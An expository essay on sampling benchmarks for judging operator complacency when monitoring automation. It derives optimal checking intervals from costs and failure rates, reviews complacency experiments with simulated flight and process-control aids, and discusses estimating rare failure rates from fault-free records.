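# Why benchmarks for monitoring automation require failure rates that operators cannot know

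## What is a sampling benchmark, and where does the failure rate enter it?

People who supervise automated systems spend most of their time watching rather than acting. A pilot watches an autopilot, a control-room worker watches a chemical plant that regulates itself, and a pharmacist watches a machine that fills prescriptions. The supervisor, or operator, checks from time to time whether the automation is still working properly. Each check, which engineers also call a sample, takes time or attention that the operator could have spent on something else.

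When an operator misses a failure, investigators often blame complacency, meaning that the operator trusted the system too much and checked it too seldom. A sampling benchmark is a calculated rate of checking that an analyst compares with the operator's actual rate to judge whether the operator checked too seldom. The calculation requires the cost of each check, the cost of an unnoticed failure, and the failure rate. An employer can usually estimate the two costs roughly, but the failure rate is harder to estimate because someone who works with good automation may go years without seeing it fail.

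### Why a missed failure does not prove complacency

Investigators have used the word "complacency" loosely. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an aviation consultancy's review of the term, cites the complaint that a standard scheme for classifying human error in accidents lists complacency as an adverse mental state but never defines it. The review also describes an analysis by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch of accidents and incidents to track workers back to 2005, in which "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor, present in 75% of them. In one near miss, close to Bessacarr in Doncaster in May 2015, a team walked back from its work site while trains were still running. They had done the same thing earlier that day without incident, so they assumed it would be fine after lunch. The whole team agreed afterwards that complacency had played a part. Perhaps it had,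 but the label is based on the near miss and one earlier walk, and nobody needed to work out how dangerous the walk was to apply it.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who study how people work with machines, objected to this habit in *Attention and Complacency* (2000). An operator with several tasks, one of them automated, cannot watch them all at once, so even one who divides attention in the best possible way will miss some failures. A missed failure therefore doesn't show that the operator was complacent. Showing that would require recording how often the operator looked at the automated task, calculating how often it would have been best to look, and finding that the operator looked less often. Moray and Inagaki also thought that calling operators complacent put the blame in the wrong place. In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, they write that "so-called complacent behaviour may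 rather be the fault of poor systems design". If a control room gives one person more to watch than anyone can, any operator there will miss failures.

Moray (2003), in *Monitoring, Complacency, Scepticism and Eutactic Behaviour*, named the possible results of comparing how often an operator checks a machine with the optimum. An operator who checks less often than the optimum is complacent, one who checks more often is sceptical, and one who checks exactly as often is eutactic, from the Greek for "well ordered". Scepticism in this sense is also a fault, because a sceptical operator neglects other work to check a machine that does not need checking. These definitions make complacency a relation between two rates rather than a trait of the operator's character. An observer can measure the operator's actual rate with an eye tracker or a log of button presses, but someone has to calculate the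 optimal rate.

Moray and Inagaki relied on a limit on attention that was already familiar. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, a report for NASA, started from the fact that an observer cannot look at two distant instruments at once and so has to look at them in turn. They proposed using queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to calculate the probability that two instruments will need attention at the same time. When that happens, even a conscientious observer has to leave one of them until later.

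Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the field and concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention, that experts show it as well as novices, and that simple practice does not cure it. These findings could reflect a persistent weakness of human attention, or they could reflect sensible behavior, since a sensible operator would also check less when other work becomes pressing, even after extensive practice. Telling the two apart requires knowing how much checking is optimal, which depends on the kind of failure the operator is looking for.

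### Faults that stay until somebody finds them

Some failures persist until somebody checks for them. If a controller stops tracking the level in a tank correctly, it stays in error until then, so a late check still finds the fault, but after more damage. For these failures, the operator decides how long to wait between checks.

Let a check cost c, and let an undetected fault cost k for every hour it lasts. Let λ be the failure rate, here the expected number of faults per hour. If the operator checks every T hours, the checks themselves cost c/T per hour. A fault can begin at any moment between two checks, so on average it lasts T/2 hours before the next check reveals it, and costs kT/2. Faults arrive at the rate λ, which makes their cost λkT/2 per hour. Together:

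cost per hour ≈ c/T + λkT/2

The first term falls as the operator waits longer and the second term rises. Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives c/T² = λk/2, and so the best interval is

T* = √(2c/(λk))

At this interval the two terms are equal: an operator who checks optimally spends as much on checking as the remaining undetected faults cost.

Suppose a check costs 1 unit and a fault costs 1,000 units an hour. With one fault in 500 hours, λk is 2 and the best interval is 1 hour. Checks then cost 1 unit an hour and faults cost another 1 unit an hour on average, for a total of 2. With one fault in 50,000 hours, λk is 0.02, the best interval is 10 hours, and the total is 0.2 units an hour. The failure rate has fallen by a factor of 100 but the rate of checking by only a factor of 10, because the best rate of checking is proportional to the square root of λ. The common idea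 that operators should monitor in proportion to a system's unreliability is therefore wrong for this kind of fault, although they should check less reliable systems more often.

The model makes the simplifying assumptions that a check always reveals a fault, that repair follows at once, and that faults arrive at a steady rate. It also ignores the chance of a second fault before the next check. This hardly matters here, because the chance of even one fault between two optimal checks is about 0.2% in the first case and 0.02% in the second.

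The argument depends more on the assumption that only a check reveals the fault. Many systems have alarms, and a fault that sets off an alarm needs no check, so the λ in the formula is the rate of silent faults. If a system fails once in 500 hours and its alarm catches 99 failures out of 100, silent faults occur once in 50,000 hours, and the best interval between checks rises from 1 hour to 10. An operator who has seen many failures with alarms may still not know how often the system fails without one.

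For an operator with several tasks, the check cost c is mostly the value of whatever goes undone during the check. On a busy shift, c might rise from 1 unit to 4. With one fault in 500 hours, the best interval between checks then doubles to 2 hours, so an operator who checks half as often under load is still eutactic. The pattern that Parasuraman and Manzey describe, less checking under competing demands, therefore does not by itself show that operators check too little.

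The arithmetic also supports Moray and Inagaki's complaint about judging operators by results. Under optimal checking, a fault in the less reliable system lasts half an hour on average and costs 500 units, while a fault in the more reliable system lasts 5 hours and costs 5,000. An investigator who finds that nobody had checked the more reliable system for hours, and that the damage was ten times as great as in the other system, may well blame complacency, even though the operator checked at the optimal rate. An operator who checks the more reliable system only every 100 hours, a tenth of the optimal rate, is complacent by Moray's definition but has about a 96% chance of working 2,000 hours without a fault.

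### Errors that pass by once

Other failures affect only one output. A dispensing machine might put the wrong tablets in one bottle and fill the next one correctly. Unless somebody checks that particular bottle, the error leaves the building, and checking a later bottle cannot undo it. For a one-off error like this, the failure rate is a probability per output, p, and the operator has to decide whether to check each output.

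Let a missed error cost L. Checking an output costs c. Leaving it alone costs pL on average. The operator should check when pL is greater than c, in other words when

p > c/L

If a check counts as a loss of 1 unit and a missed error as a loss of 1,000, the threshold is a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. The operator should check every output if the machine's failure rate is above that threshold, and none if it is below. As long as all outputs look equally risky and a check serves only to catch an error in the output being checked, checking one output in ten is never better than the better of those two options.

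So the optimum for one-off errors can be to miss every one of them. Suppose that p is 1 in 2,000. Checking everything costs 1 unit per output and checking nothing costs half a unit. The eutactic operator never checks, and fails to detect 100% of the errors. A detection score of zero looks like the worst possible monitoring, and in this case it goes with the best possible policy. (An organisation that finds this intolerable has probably set L too low. In that case it should raise L, which lowers the threshold.)

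A check that catches only some errors raises the threshold. If a pharmacist notices only half of the wrongly filled bottles they check, each check saves half as much on average and is worth doing only when p exceeds 1 in 500. The rule therefore implies that checking is less worthwhile when pharmacists are tired or hurried and miss more errors.

The threshold may also explain a finding by Bagheri and Jamieson (2004). In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, they assigned a penalty to the way participants in a flight simulation divided their attention among several tasks, one of which was automated. They found that the optimal sampling strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. This cannot happen with persistent faults in the model above, because the square-root formula makes the best interval change with λ. It can easily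 happen with one-off errors. If the threshold is 1 error in 1,000 outputs, a machine that is wrong once in 10 and one that is wrong once in 100 are both well above it, so the best strategy for either is to check every output. Bagheri and Jamieson may have reached their result in a different way, but a benchmark need not depend on the exact failure rate when every rate under consideration is on the same side of the threshold. The operator then only needs to know which side that is, though with very reliable automation this may be no easier than knowing the rate.

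### What a wrong failure rate costs

Both models treat the failure rate as a known number. If that number is wrong, the benchmark is wrong too, and the same formulas show how much the error matters.

For persistent faults, divide the cost of checking every T hours by the cost of checking at the best interval T*. The costs c and k and the rate λ cancel, leaving (T/T* + T*/T)/2. Now suppose that the operator, or whoever calculates the benchmark, assumes a failure rate that is too high or too low by a factor r. The interval is then wrong by a factor √r, because of the square root in the formula for T*. The cost rises by the factor

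(√r + 1/√r)/2

For r = 2 this is 1.06, and for r = 4 it is 1.25. A person who is wrong about the failure rate by a factor of four therefore pays only a quarter more than someone who knows it exactly. For r = 10 the factor is 1.74, for r = 100 it is 5.05, and for r = 1,000 it is nearly 16. An engineer who has the rate to within a factor of two or three can use the benchmark without much worry. Someone who cannot tell one fault in 500 hours from one in 50,000 cannot do so, and it is at least possible that many operators of reliable systems are in that position. (How much they could learn from experience is a separate question.)

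The table gives the cost per hour for three intervals and three true failure rates, using the same costs as before. Each interval is best for one of the rates.

| Time between checks | One fault in 500 hours | One fault in 5,000 hours | One fault in 50,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2.00 | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| 3.16 hours | 3.48 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| 10 hours | 10.10 | 1.10 | 0.20 |

In the formula, an assumed rate 100 times too low multiplies the cost by 5.05, the same factor as an assumed rate 100 times too high. But the low estimate loses ten times as many units. An operator who takes the worst system for the best one checks every 10 hours and incurs 10.1 units an hour when 2 was possible, a loss of 8.1. An operator who takes the best system for the worst checks every hour and incurs 1.01 units an hour when 0.2 was possible, a loss of 0.81. The low estimate is also harder to notice, because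 the cost of checks is spread over the hours, while the cost of too few checks comes all at once, on average once in 500 hours.

Checking about every three hours, as in the middle row, costs 1.74 times the minimum at either extreme and is optimal at the middle rate. Other intervals could be much worse for an operator who knows only that the rate lies somewhere in this range. But Moray's labels can't be applied to this operator without knowing the true rate. With the same habits and costs, an operator who checks every 3.16 hours is complacent if the rate is one fault in 500 hours and sceptical if it is one in 50,000.

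One-off errors follow a different pattern, because the operator's choice changes only at the threshold. If the assumed and true probabilities are on the same side of 1 in 1,000, the mistake does no harm. An operator who believes that p is 1 in 100,000 when it is really 1 in 2,000 is wrong by a factor of 50 but is still right not to check. If the probabilities are on opposite sides, the damage depends on how far the true one is from the threshold. An operator who assumes 1 in 10,000 when the truth is 1 in 100 leaves every output unchecked and loses 10 units per output on average, where checking would have cost 1. At worst, a belief that is wrong by a factor of r multiplies the cost by almost r. This happens when the assumed probability is just on the wrong side of the threshold and the true one is far from it on the other side. With r = 100, the cost can therefore rise almost a hundredfold,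 against about fivefold for persistent faults, because a late check still finds a persistent fault but not an earlier one-off error.

### Whose failure rate belongs in the benchmark?

Moray and Inagaki's argument depends on an optimal level of monitoring, which cannot be calculated without a failure rate. It is unclear whether operators should monitor in proportion to a system's actual reliability or to the reliability they perceive.

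Suppose a system develops a silent fault once in 500 hours. The operator has never seen one, believes they occur once in 50,000 hours, and checks every 10 hours. That is a tenth as often as is optimal for the actual fault rate, so the operator is complacent by that standard. But it is exactly optimal for the rate the operator mistakenly believes, and by that standard the operator is eutactic. Which description is right depends on which rate the benchmark should use.

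Each answer faces a serious objection. A true-rate benchmark, which uses the system's actual failure rate whether or not the operator could know it, may condemn people for lacking information that nobody gave them. That is close to the unfair blame that Moray and Inagaki set out to remove. A benchmark that uses the rate the operator perceives has the opposite defect, because it excuses every belief. An operator who is convinced that the system never fails has a λ of zero and an infinite best interval, and so is eutactic without ever looking. For "complacent" to remain a criticism, it has to cover some cases in which people have poor grounds for believing a machine is reliable.

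In a 2012 conference paper summarised by Aerossurance, Gemma Innes-Jones approached a similar problem through accident investigation. She described the operator as weighing the perceived benefit of less monitoring, a lower workload, against the perceived risk that the automation will fail. She proposed that investigators drop the word "complacency" and ask whether the person failed to perceive a risk or perceived it and accepted it. In the cost model, an operator who fails to perceive the risk has the wrong λ, while one who perceives and accepts it has the right λ but puts a higher value on c, or a lower one on k, than the employer does. Both may check every 10 hours, so an investigator cannot tell from the interval alone which mistake an operator has made. The remedy for the first is information about failures, and for the second an argument about priorities. Her distinction does not settle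 what the operator ought to have perceived.

The older sampling theory behind these benchmarks did not need to address this question. Senders (1964) takes as given the bandwidth of each signal (roughly, how fast it fluctuates) and the accuracy with which the observer must read it. Sheridan (1970) takes as given the payoffs and the probabilities that describe how the process may change after the supervisor's last look. These assumptions are fairly harmless for a moving dial, because anyone who watches the needle for a few minutes can see how fast it moves. In their 1966 report, Senders and colleagues also let the time until the next look depend on the last reading, so that the observer would look back sooner at a needle near its limit. The operator of a system with rare, sudden faults has neither kind of information. A check that finds the system working does not show how close the next fault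 is, and a long series of such checks looks much the same whether faults occur once in 5,000 hours or once in 50,000.

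## How have experiments on complacency supplied the failure rate?

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the failure rate, which operators in a control room don't know. The experimenter could therefore use it to calculate how often participants should have checked the automation. The best-known experiments on complacency instead scored participants on how many failures they caught. Later researchers did set standards for checking, but two of the main attempts don't seem to use the failure rate.

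### Scoring people by the failures they catch

Much of the evidence for complacency goes back to *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people completed four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They did tracking and fuel-management tasks by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to notice any malfunction the routine missed. The routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected, stayed constant at a high or low level for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. Participants caught 33% of the routine's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes with the automation.

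The experimenters set the automation's reliability themselves, but they judged one group's monitoring against another group's performance. The comparison shows that people with the same tasks could catch many more failures, but not that catching them was worth the tracking and fuel management they would have had to neglect. The detection scores can't rule out that the participants who caught 82% were sceptical in Moray's sense and that those who caught 33% monitored about the right amount.

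One part of the result counts against the idea that participants were dividing their attention sensibly. Under constant reliability, they detected failures poorly whether the reliability was low or high. People whose routine often missed malfunctions had more to gain from checking than people whose routine seldom missed any, so a sensible operator would have checked more often. Another part of the result fits the cost model more easily. When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently and the reliability of the automation made no difference. With nothing else to do, an operator loses almost nothing by checking, so the best interval between checks is close to zero at any failure rate.

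In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) made the automation more realistic by having it fail only once in a 30-minute session. One group did all three flight tasks together, another did only the monitoring, and a third did a simple vigilance task, in which a person watches a display for an occasional signal. Participants doing all three tasks were worse at noticing the automation failure than engine malfunctions when they had manual control. More of them caught the failure if it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. The vigilance group showed the same decline, but the group that only monitored did equally well early and late.

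Whether participants should check less as such a session goes on depends on what they know. Suppose they know that exactly one failure will occur, at a random moment in the half hour. At the start, the chance of a failure in the next minute is 1 in 30. After 20 minutes without one, it is 1 in 10, and by the square-root rule for persistent faults they should be checking about 1.7 times as often as at the start. A falling detection rate would then reflect a clear mistake. Participants who know nothing about the schedule, even if it is the same one, have some reason to check less after 20 minutes of faultless operation.

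The decline in the vigilance group suggests that not all of the effect comes from calculation. Those participants had no competing tasks, and a tired or bored observer may stop noticing things. But a detection score cannot show whether people looked less often or looked without noticing.

### One failure in half an hour, or in two weeks

Even the single-failure experiment has a high failure rate by industrial standards. Craig, writing about vigilance in 1984, estimated that in some industrial jobs a critical signal (an event the worker is there to notice) comes about once in two weeks. With a 40-hour week, that is one signal in 80 working hours. The experiment had one failure in half an hour, a rate 160 times higher.

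With the costs used so far, the best interval between checks for a persistent fault is about 1.9 minutes at the laboratory rate and 24 minutes at Craig's rate. A factory worker who checked at the laboratory interval would incur more than six times the minimum cost, nearly all of it from checks that found nothing.

The opposite mistake bears more directly on the experiments. Most participants have spent their lives with machines that rarely break. If they bring the 24-minute habit to a half-hour session, they will look about once and will probably let a failure go unnoticed for some time. Judged by the failure rate in the program, they are badly complacent, but their habit may suit every machine they have used before. A low detection score does not show whether they are careless or came with the wrong expectations. Twenty or thirty minutes may also be too short to correct those expectations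 when the only failure comes near the end.

### An optimum that ignores reliability

Bagheri and Jamieson tried to calculate the best sampling strategy, which the early experiments lacked. They found that reliability made no difference to it, but this can only hold within some range of failure rates, because automation that never fails needs no checking.

For one-off errors, reliability drops out when every rate is on the same side of the threshold. A time limit on each malfunction has a similar effect, and it suits a flight simulation better. Suppose that a malfunction stays visible for w minutes and that a participant who has not looked by then misses it for good, at a cost of L. A participant who looks every T minutes, where T is at least w, catches a fraction w/T of the malfunctions. If the automation lets λ malfunctions through per minute, the cost per minute is

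c/T + λL(1 − w/T) = λL + (c − λLw)/T

The interval T appears only in the last term, so the best choice depends on whether c − λLw is positive or negative. If λLw is greater than c, the term is negative and the cost falls as T gets shorter, until T equals w, because looking more often than that catches nothing extra. If λLw is less than c, every look costs more than it saves, so the best policy is never to look. The best interval is therefore w for every failure rate above c/(Lw).

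Suppose a malfunction stays visible for one minute, and the loss is 1 unit for each check and 1,000 units for each missed malfunction. Checking then breaks even at one malfunction per 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. The table compares this case with a fault that persists and causes a loss of 1,000 units an hour.

| Failures that the automation lets through | Best interval if the fault persists | Best interval if it is visible for one minute |
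|---|---|---|
| One in 30 minutes | 1.9 minutes | 1 minute |
| One in 8 hours | 7.6 minutes | 1 minute |
| One in 80 hours | 24 minutes | Never check |

In the right-hand column, a sixteenfold change in the failure rate doesn't change the optimum, and a further tenfold change makes it optimal not to check at all. Bagheri and Jamieson's cost function may work differently. Still, Craig's industrial worker faces a failure rate at the bottom of the table, while an experimenter who compares two levels of reliability in a half-hour session is probably using rates near the top, where a reader could easily conclude that reliability doesn't matter.

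Bagheri and Jamieson also applied their model to previously reported data. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others, which agrees with the usual finding, but they became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson took this improvement as evidence against complacency. It is evidence against the common account, in which an operator starts out careful and grows lax as trust builds. It is weaker evidence against complacency in Moray's sense, because someone can improve throughout an experiment and still check too little at the end. Participants may have improved because they were learning how often the automation failed, or just because they were getting better at the other tasks.

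### Making full verification the standard

Parasuraman and Manzey answered Moray in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They accepted that a charge of complacency needs a benchmark for how much checking is appropriate, but doubted that the sampling theorem could provide one outside simple laboratory tasks. Under that theorem, which comes from communication engineering, an observer who wants to follow a fluctuating signal needs at least two readings for each cycle of its fastest fluctuation. If the fastest swing of a needle takes ten seconds, the observer has to look about every five. Their doubt seems well founded, especially for rare faults, because a pump that runs for three years and then stops has no fastest fluctuation from which to calculate an interval.

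Manzey and his colleagues in Berlin had meanwhile used a standard that requires no theory of signals. It applies to decision aids, programs that diagnose a problem and recommend a remedy. For each diagnosis, the experimenter lists the readings a person would have to consult to confirm it. An operator who consults all of them before accepting the diagnosis is eutactic, and an operator who consults fewer is complacent to some degree. The experimenter can score this from a log of mouse clicks without using a failure rate.

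Bahner, Hüper and Manzey used this standard in 2008 with 24 participants, who supervised a simulated process with such an aid. During training, the experimenters exposed some participants to wrong diagnoses and told the others only that failures could occur. Both groups did not sufficiently verify some diagnoses, but those who had seen wrong ones checked more thoroughly. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of the participants accepted it, according to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012).

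*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports a companion experiment and describes more fully what participants knew. Twenty-four engineering students, one of whom the experimenters later excluded, supervised the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. A diagnostic aid raised an alarm when something broke and displayed a diagnosis and a list of repairs. The students could check the system themselves by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but each reading disappeared after ten seconds. They also had to record a value every minute and respond to a signal that appeared at random.

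The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it, but gave them no failure rate. In training, the aid handled all ten faults correctly for half the students and missed two of the ten for the other half. The main run lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

On average, the students opened 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, regardless of their training, and 74% of them accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end. The full-verification standard counts this as complacency, even though each student had by then seen either 19 or 21 correct diagnoses and no wrong ones. The two faults that the aid missed in training were failures to raise an alarm, so they gave no direct evidence about the quality of its diagnoses. The standard required the students to act as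 if the next diagnosis could well be wrong, after a vague warning and an unbroken run of correct diagnoses.

A wrong diagnosis is close to a one-off error, and verifying a diagnosis is worthwhile only if the probability of error exceeds c/L. Anyone who calls full verification optimal therefore assumes that the aid is wrong more often than that. If the threshold is 1 in 1,000, the assumption holds for the aid in the main run, which erred once in 12 displayed diagnoses, but not for an aid that errs once in 10,000. An operator who verified every diagnosis from the better aid would waste effort and still get a perfect score.

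The condition is stricter when an operator can verify a diagnosis in parts. In a later version of the simulation, according to Manzey and colleagues, an operator can verify most diagnoses by opening two to four readings. Suppose that there are four and that opening each uses a quarter of a unit. If the first three would expose 90% of wrong diagnoses and the fourth the remaining 10%, the fourth is worth opening when 0.1 × p × 1,000 exceeds 0.25, which means when p exceeds 1 in 400. For an aid that is wrong once in 600 times, the expected loss per diagnosis is about 0.92 units if the operator opens three readings, 1 if they open all four and 1.67 if they open none. An operator who stops after three is following the best of these policies but gets a verification score of 0.75.

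The experiment also left open how students should weigh the effort of checking against the harm of a wrong diagnosis. Each student received €40 for completing the study, with no stated bonus for a correct diagnosis or penalty for a wrong one. A student who imagined a crew running out of oxygen would have checked even if a failure was very unlikely, while one who thought of the study as a computer exercise might have checked only if a failure was fairly likely. An instruction to cross-check can in a sense replace this calculation, since an operator who ignores it has disobeyed regardless of the effort or harm involved. But disobedience is different from complacency, and an employer still needs the failure rate, p, to judge whether the instruction is a good one.

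### Checks for faults that raise no alarm

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had no list of necessary readings for the periods when the aid reported nothing wrong, so they counted mouse clicks in the two minutes before each fault and took more clicks as a sign of less complacency. Students who had met faults the aid overlooked in training made 19.06 clicks a minute, and those who had only heard the warning made 14.43. When the aid first overlooked a fault in the main run, 18.2% of the students who had met such faults in training failed to catch it in time, compared with 80% of those who had only heard the warning. The figures for the second overlooked fault were 18.2% and 22.2%.

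An overlooked fault persists until somebody finds it, so the square-root formula applies. The aid overlooked two faults in 100 minutes. At that rate, and with the assumed costs, the best interval between checks is about two and a half minutes. Checking all five subsystems takes at least five clicks, and even the group that clicked less made enough clicks for nearly three full checks a minute, though some of the clicks may have served the other tasks. Under these costs, both groups are extremely sceptical. If a silent fault were vastly more costly, as it might be on a spacecraft, both could be complacent, so the click counts alone establish only the difference between the groups.

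That difference could be reasonable. By the square-root rule, a ratio of 19.06 to 14.43 is right if the group with the higher figure believes silent faults are about 1.7 times as common as the other group does. Students who had seen the aid miss two faults in ten had good reason to believe the difference was at least that large. But the true rate in the main run was the same for everyone, so a benchmark based on it would have given both groups the same target.

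The students who detected the first overlooked fault did not differ significantly in how much they clicked to check from those who missed it. In a sample of 23 this is weak evidence, but it does not support inferring how often people looked from what they caught.

The two Berlin experiments also suggest that a system doesn't have a single failure rate for a benchmark to use. Students who saw the aid miss faults in training checked more while it was silent, but did not change how they verified its diagnoses. In an earlier experiment that Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey describe, participants who saw wrong diagnoses in training verified diagnoses more carefully but did not check more while the aid was silent. People seem to have judged separately how often the aid missed a fault and how often it misdiagnosed one. If the two kinds of failure had separate causes, they were right to do so, and an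 analyst would need a rate for each.

### The same evidence with two different rates

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), repeated the test with 88 engineering students and a version of the aid that carried out the repair itself once the student confirmed the diagnosis. The experimenters told the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always cross-check it. Over the longer sessions, students who met a wrong diagnosis at the start opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, and those who did not opened 92.0%. Both figures are far above the 60% of the earlier experiment. The students may have checked more because the new aid left them less to do after each diagnosis, or because they had to pass a skills test before taking part.

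Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis that ended their session. Six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, so they count as eutactic by the full-verification standard. Some of these five appear to have looked at the readings without taking them in. If that is common, the threshold for checking is higher than c/L.

The phrase "true failure rate" also fits only loosely when an experiment has one failure. Some students saw five correct diagnoses before the aid gave its first wrong one, and others saw 20. Calculated afterwards, the error rate was 1 in 6 for the shorter session and 1 in 21 for the longer. In this simulation, a wrong repair order wastes the 60 seconds a repair takes. If verification takes 6 seconds and the wasted minute is the only loss, verifying saves time on average only when the error rate is above 1 in 10. By that standard, students in the shorter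 session should have verified every diagnosis and those in the longer session none. Yet when the sixth diagnosis appeared, both groups had received the same instructions, expected the same length of session and seen five correct diagnoses.

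## How much can an operator learn about a rare failure rate from experience?

An operator who hasn't been told the failure rate can try to estimate it by dividing the number of failures by the hours worked. That works well for a machine that has failed 40 times. With good automation the count is usually zero or one, so the estimate is either zero, which is almost certainly too low, or a figure that depends on when the single failure happened. A long run without failures is still evidence against high failure rates, and a short calculation shows which rates it excludes.

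### What a run without failures excludes

Suppose that each output of a machine is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that n outputs in a row are correct is then (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a long run of correct outputs would take extraordinary luck. By a common convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would make the run less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains satisfies

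(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, 3/n is a 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate after n correct outputs and no wrong ones. Whatever the true rate is, the chance of getting an error-free run that puts the bound below it is at most about 5%. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 3/n, a claim that would also require assumptions about which rates were likely beforehand. The 5% cutoff is arbitrary. A cutoff of 1% gives a bound of 4.6/n, and a cutoff of 20% gives 1.6/n.

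Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought the rule to doctors in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) report in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that its examples included a surgeon's perfect record and an airline that had never had a fatality. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues restated the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) because colleagues were reporting series of endoscopic operations with no deaths or even no complications. They recommended it for runs of more than 30. For shorter runs, Browne proposed 3/(n + 1.7) in the published *Comments and Replies* to the article by Winkler and colleagues. This formula stays within about 1% of the exact bound for runs as short as three.

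*Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* gives an example closer to monitoring. A hospital short of beds with heart monitors moves low-risk patients to ordinary beds, and after six months and 100 patients, nobody has had a cardiac arrest. By the rule of three, the risk could still be as high as 3% per patient. The hospital can exclude a risk of 1 in 10 but not 1 in 50.

For faults that can begin at any moment, the probability of none in t hours is e^(−λt), and the same reasoning gives an upper bound of 3/t faults per hour. After 900 hours without a fault, the bound is 1 in 300 hours. With the costs used so far, the best interval between checks at that rate is about 47 minutes. Every lower rate is compatible with the record too, and the lower the rate, the longer the best interval. The operator can conclude that checking more often than every 47 minutes is probably wasteful, but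 cannot infer an upper limit on the best interval from the record.

The probability of running 900 hours without a fault is 17% if faults occur once in 500 hours, 84% if they occur once in 5,000, and 98% if they occur once in 50,000. After such a run, an operator who had thought that only the 500-hour and 50,000-hour rates were possible, and equally likely, should give odds of about 6 to 1 in favor of the better system. An operator who was undecided between 5,000 and 50,000 hours has learned almost nothing. But confusing those two rates does far less harm than mistaking the worst of the three systems for the best.

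More experience lowers the bound only slowly. An operator who works 2,000 hours a year would need 75 years without a fault to bring it down to 1 in 50,000 hours.

### Equally careful operators with different records

Luck has a large effect on records this short. Suppose that many operators each supervise an identical system for 900 hours, and that the true fault rate is one per 500 hours. They see 1.8 faults on average, but individual records vary widely. The table gives the share of operators with each record, the interval they would choose if they took the observed frequency as the true rate, and the 95% upper bound.

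| Faults seen in 900 hours | Share of operators (rounded) | Interval if the observed frequency were the true rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | Never check | 1 in 300 hours |
| One | 30% | 80 minutes | 1 in 190 hours |
| Two | 27% | 57 minutes | 1 in 143 hours |
| Three or more | 27% | 46 minutes or less | 1 in 116 hours or higher |

The best interval for this system is one hour. Of six operators who paid equal attention to equally reliable machines, one will typically have seen no failures. If an investigator later finds that this operator checked less often than the others, the difference may be due to the evidence each operator had rather than their characters.

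Seeing a single fault also lets an operator rule out very low failure rates. If the operator rejects rates that give less than a 5% chance of seeing one fault or fewer, and rates that give less than a 5% chance of seeing one or more, the remaining rates run from 1 in about 17,500 hours to 1 in 190. The best interval is then between 37 minutes and just under six hours. This range is still wide, but an operator who has seen no faults has no upper limit on the best interval. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), an article for emergency physicians, observes that the usual approximate formulas do not work when the count is zero and that clinical studies commonly report no confidence interval in that case.

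The upper bound is a poor estimate of the actual rate because it is meant to exceed it. In a simulation by Decision Science News, a website about decision-making research, testers stopped halfway to the first defect, and almost all the resulting bounds were above the true rate. An operator who treats the bound as an estimate will therefore usually check too often. If the true rate is 1 in 50,000 hours, checking every 47 minutes costs 1.3 units an hour, about six and a half times the minimum.

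### An estimate after zero failures depends on the prior

In both cost models, the expected loss from failures is proportional to the failure rate, so an operator who is unsure of the rate should put an average into the formulas, with each possible rate weighted by its probability. This average depends partly on the operator's prior, a probability distribution that describes their beliefs about the rate before seeing any evidence. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the record to give a posterior distribution, whose mean is the average the operator needs.

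Statisticians often describe a prior for an error probability with two numbers, a and b. As Winkler and colleagues explain, such a prior carries as much information as having already seen a errors in a + b outputs. After n more outputs, all correct, the mean is a/(a + b + n). The uniform prior treats every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely and has a = b = 1, which gives an estimate of

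1/(n + 2)

The Jeffreys prior is another standard choice for someone who claims to know nothing in advance. It puts more weight on probabilities near 0 and near 1, has a = b = 0.5, and gives

0.5/(n + 1)

For large n, the second estimate is half the first. The difference matters for one-off errors, where an operator should check an output only if its chance of being wrong exceeds 1 in 1,000.

| Method | Error rate after 900 correct outputs | Correct outputs needed to reach 1 in 1,000 |
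|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0 | 1 |
| Mean, Jeffreys prior | 1 in 1,802 | 499 |
| Mean, uniform prior | 1 in 902 | 998 |
| 95% upper bound | About 1 in 300 | About 3,000 |

If the only aim is to catch errors, an operator who has seen 900 correct outputs should keep checking every output under a uniform prior but check none under the Jeffreys prior. Both priors are meant to represent ignorance, and the evidence is the same. For persistent faults, the disagreement hardly matters. After 900 hours without a fault, the two priors give estimates of one fault per 900 hours and one per 1,800 hours, and the best intervals between checks are 80 and 114 minutes. Misjudging the rate by a factor of two raises the cost by only 6%.

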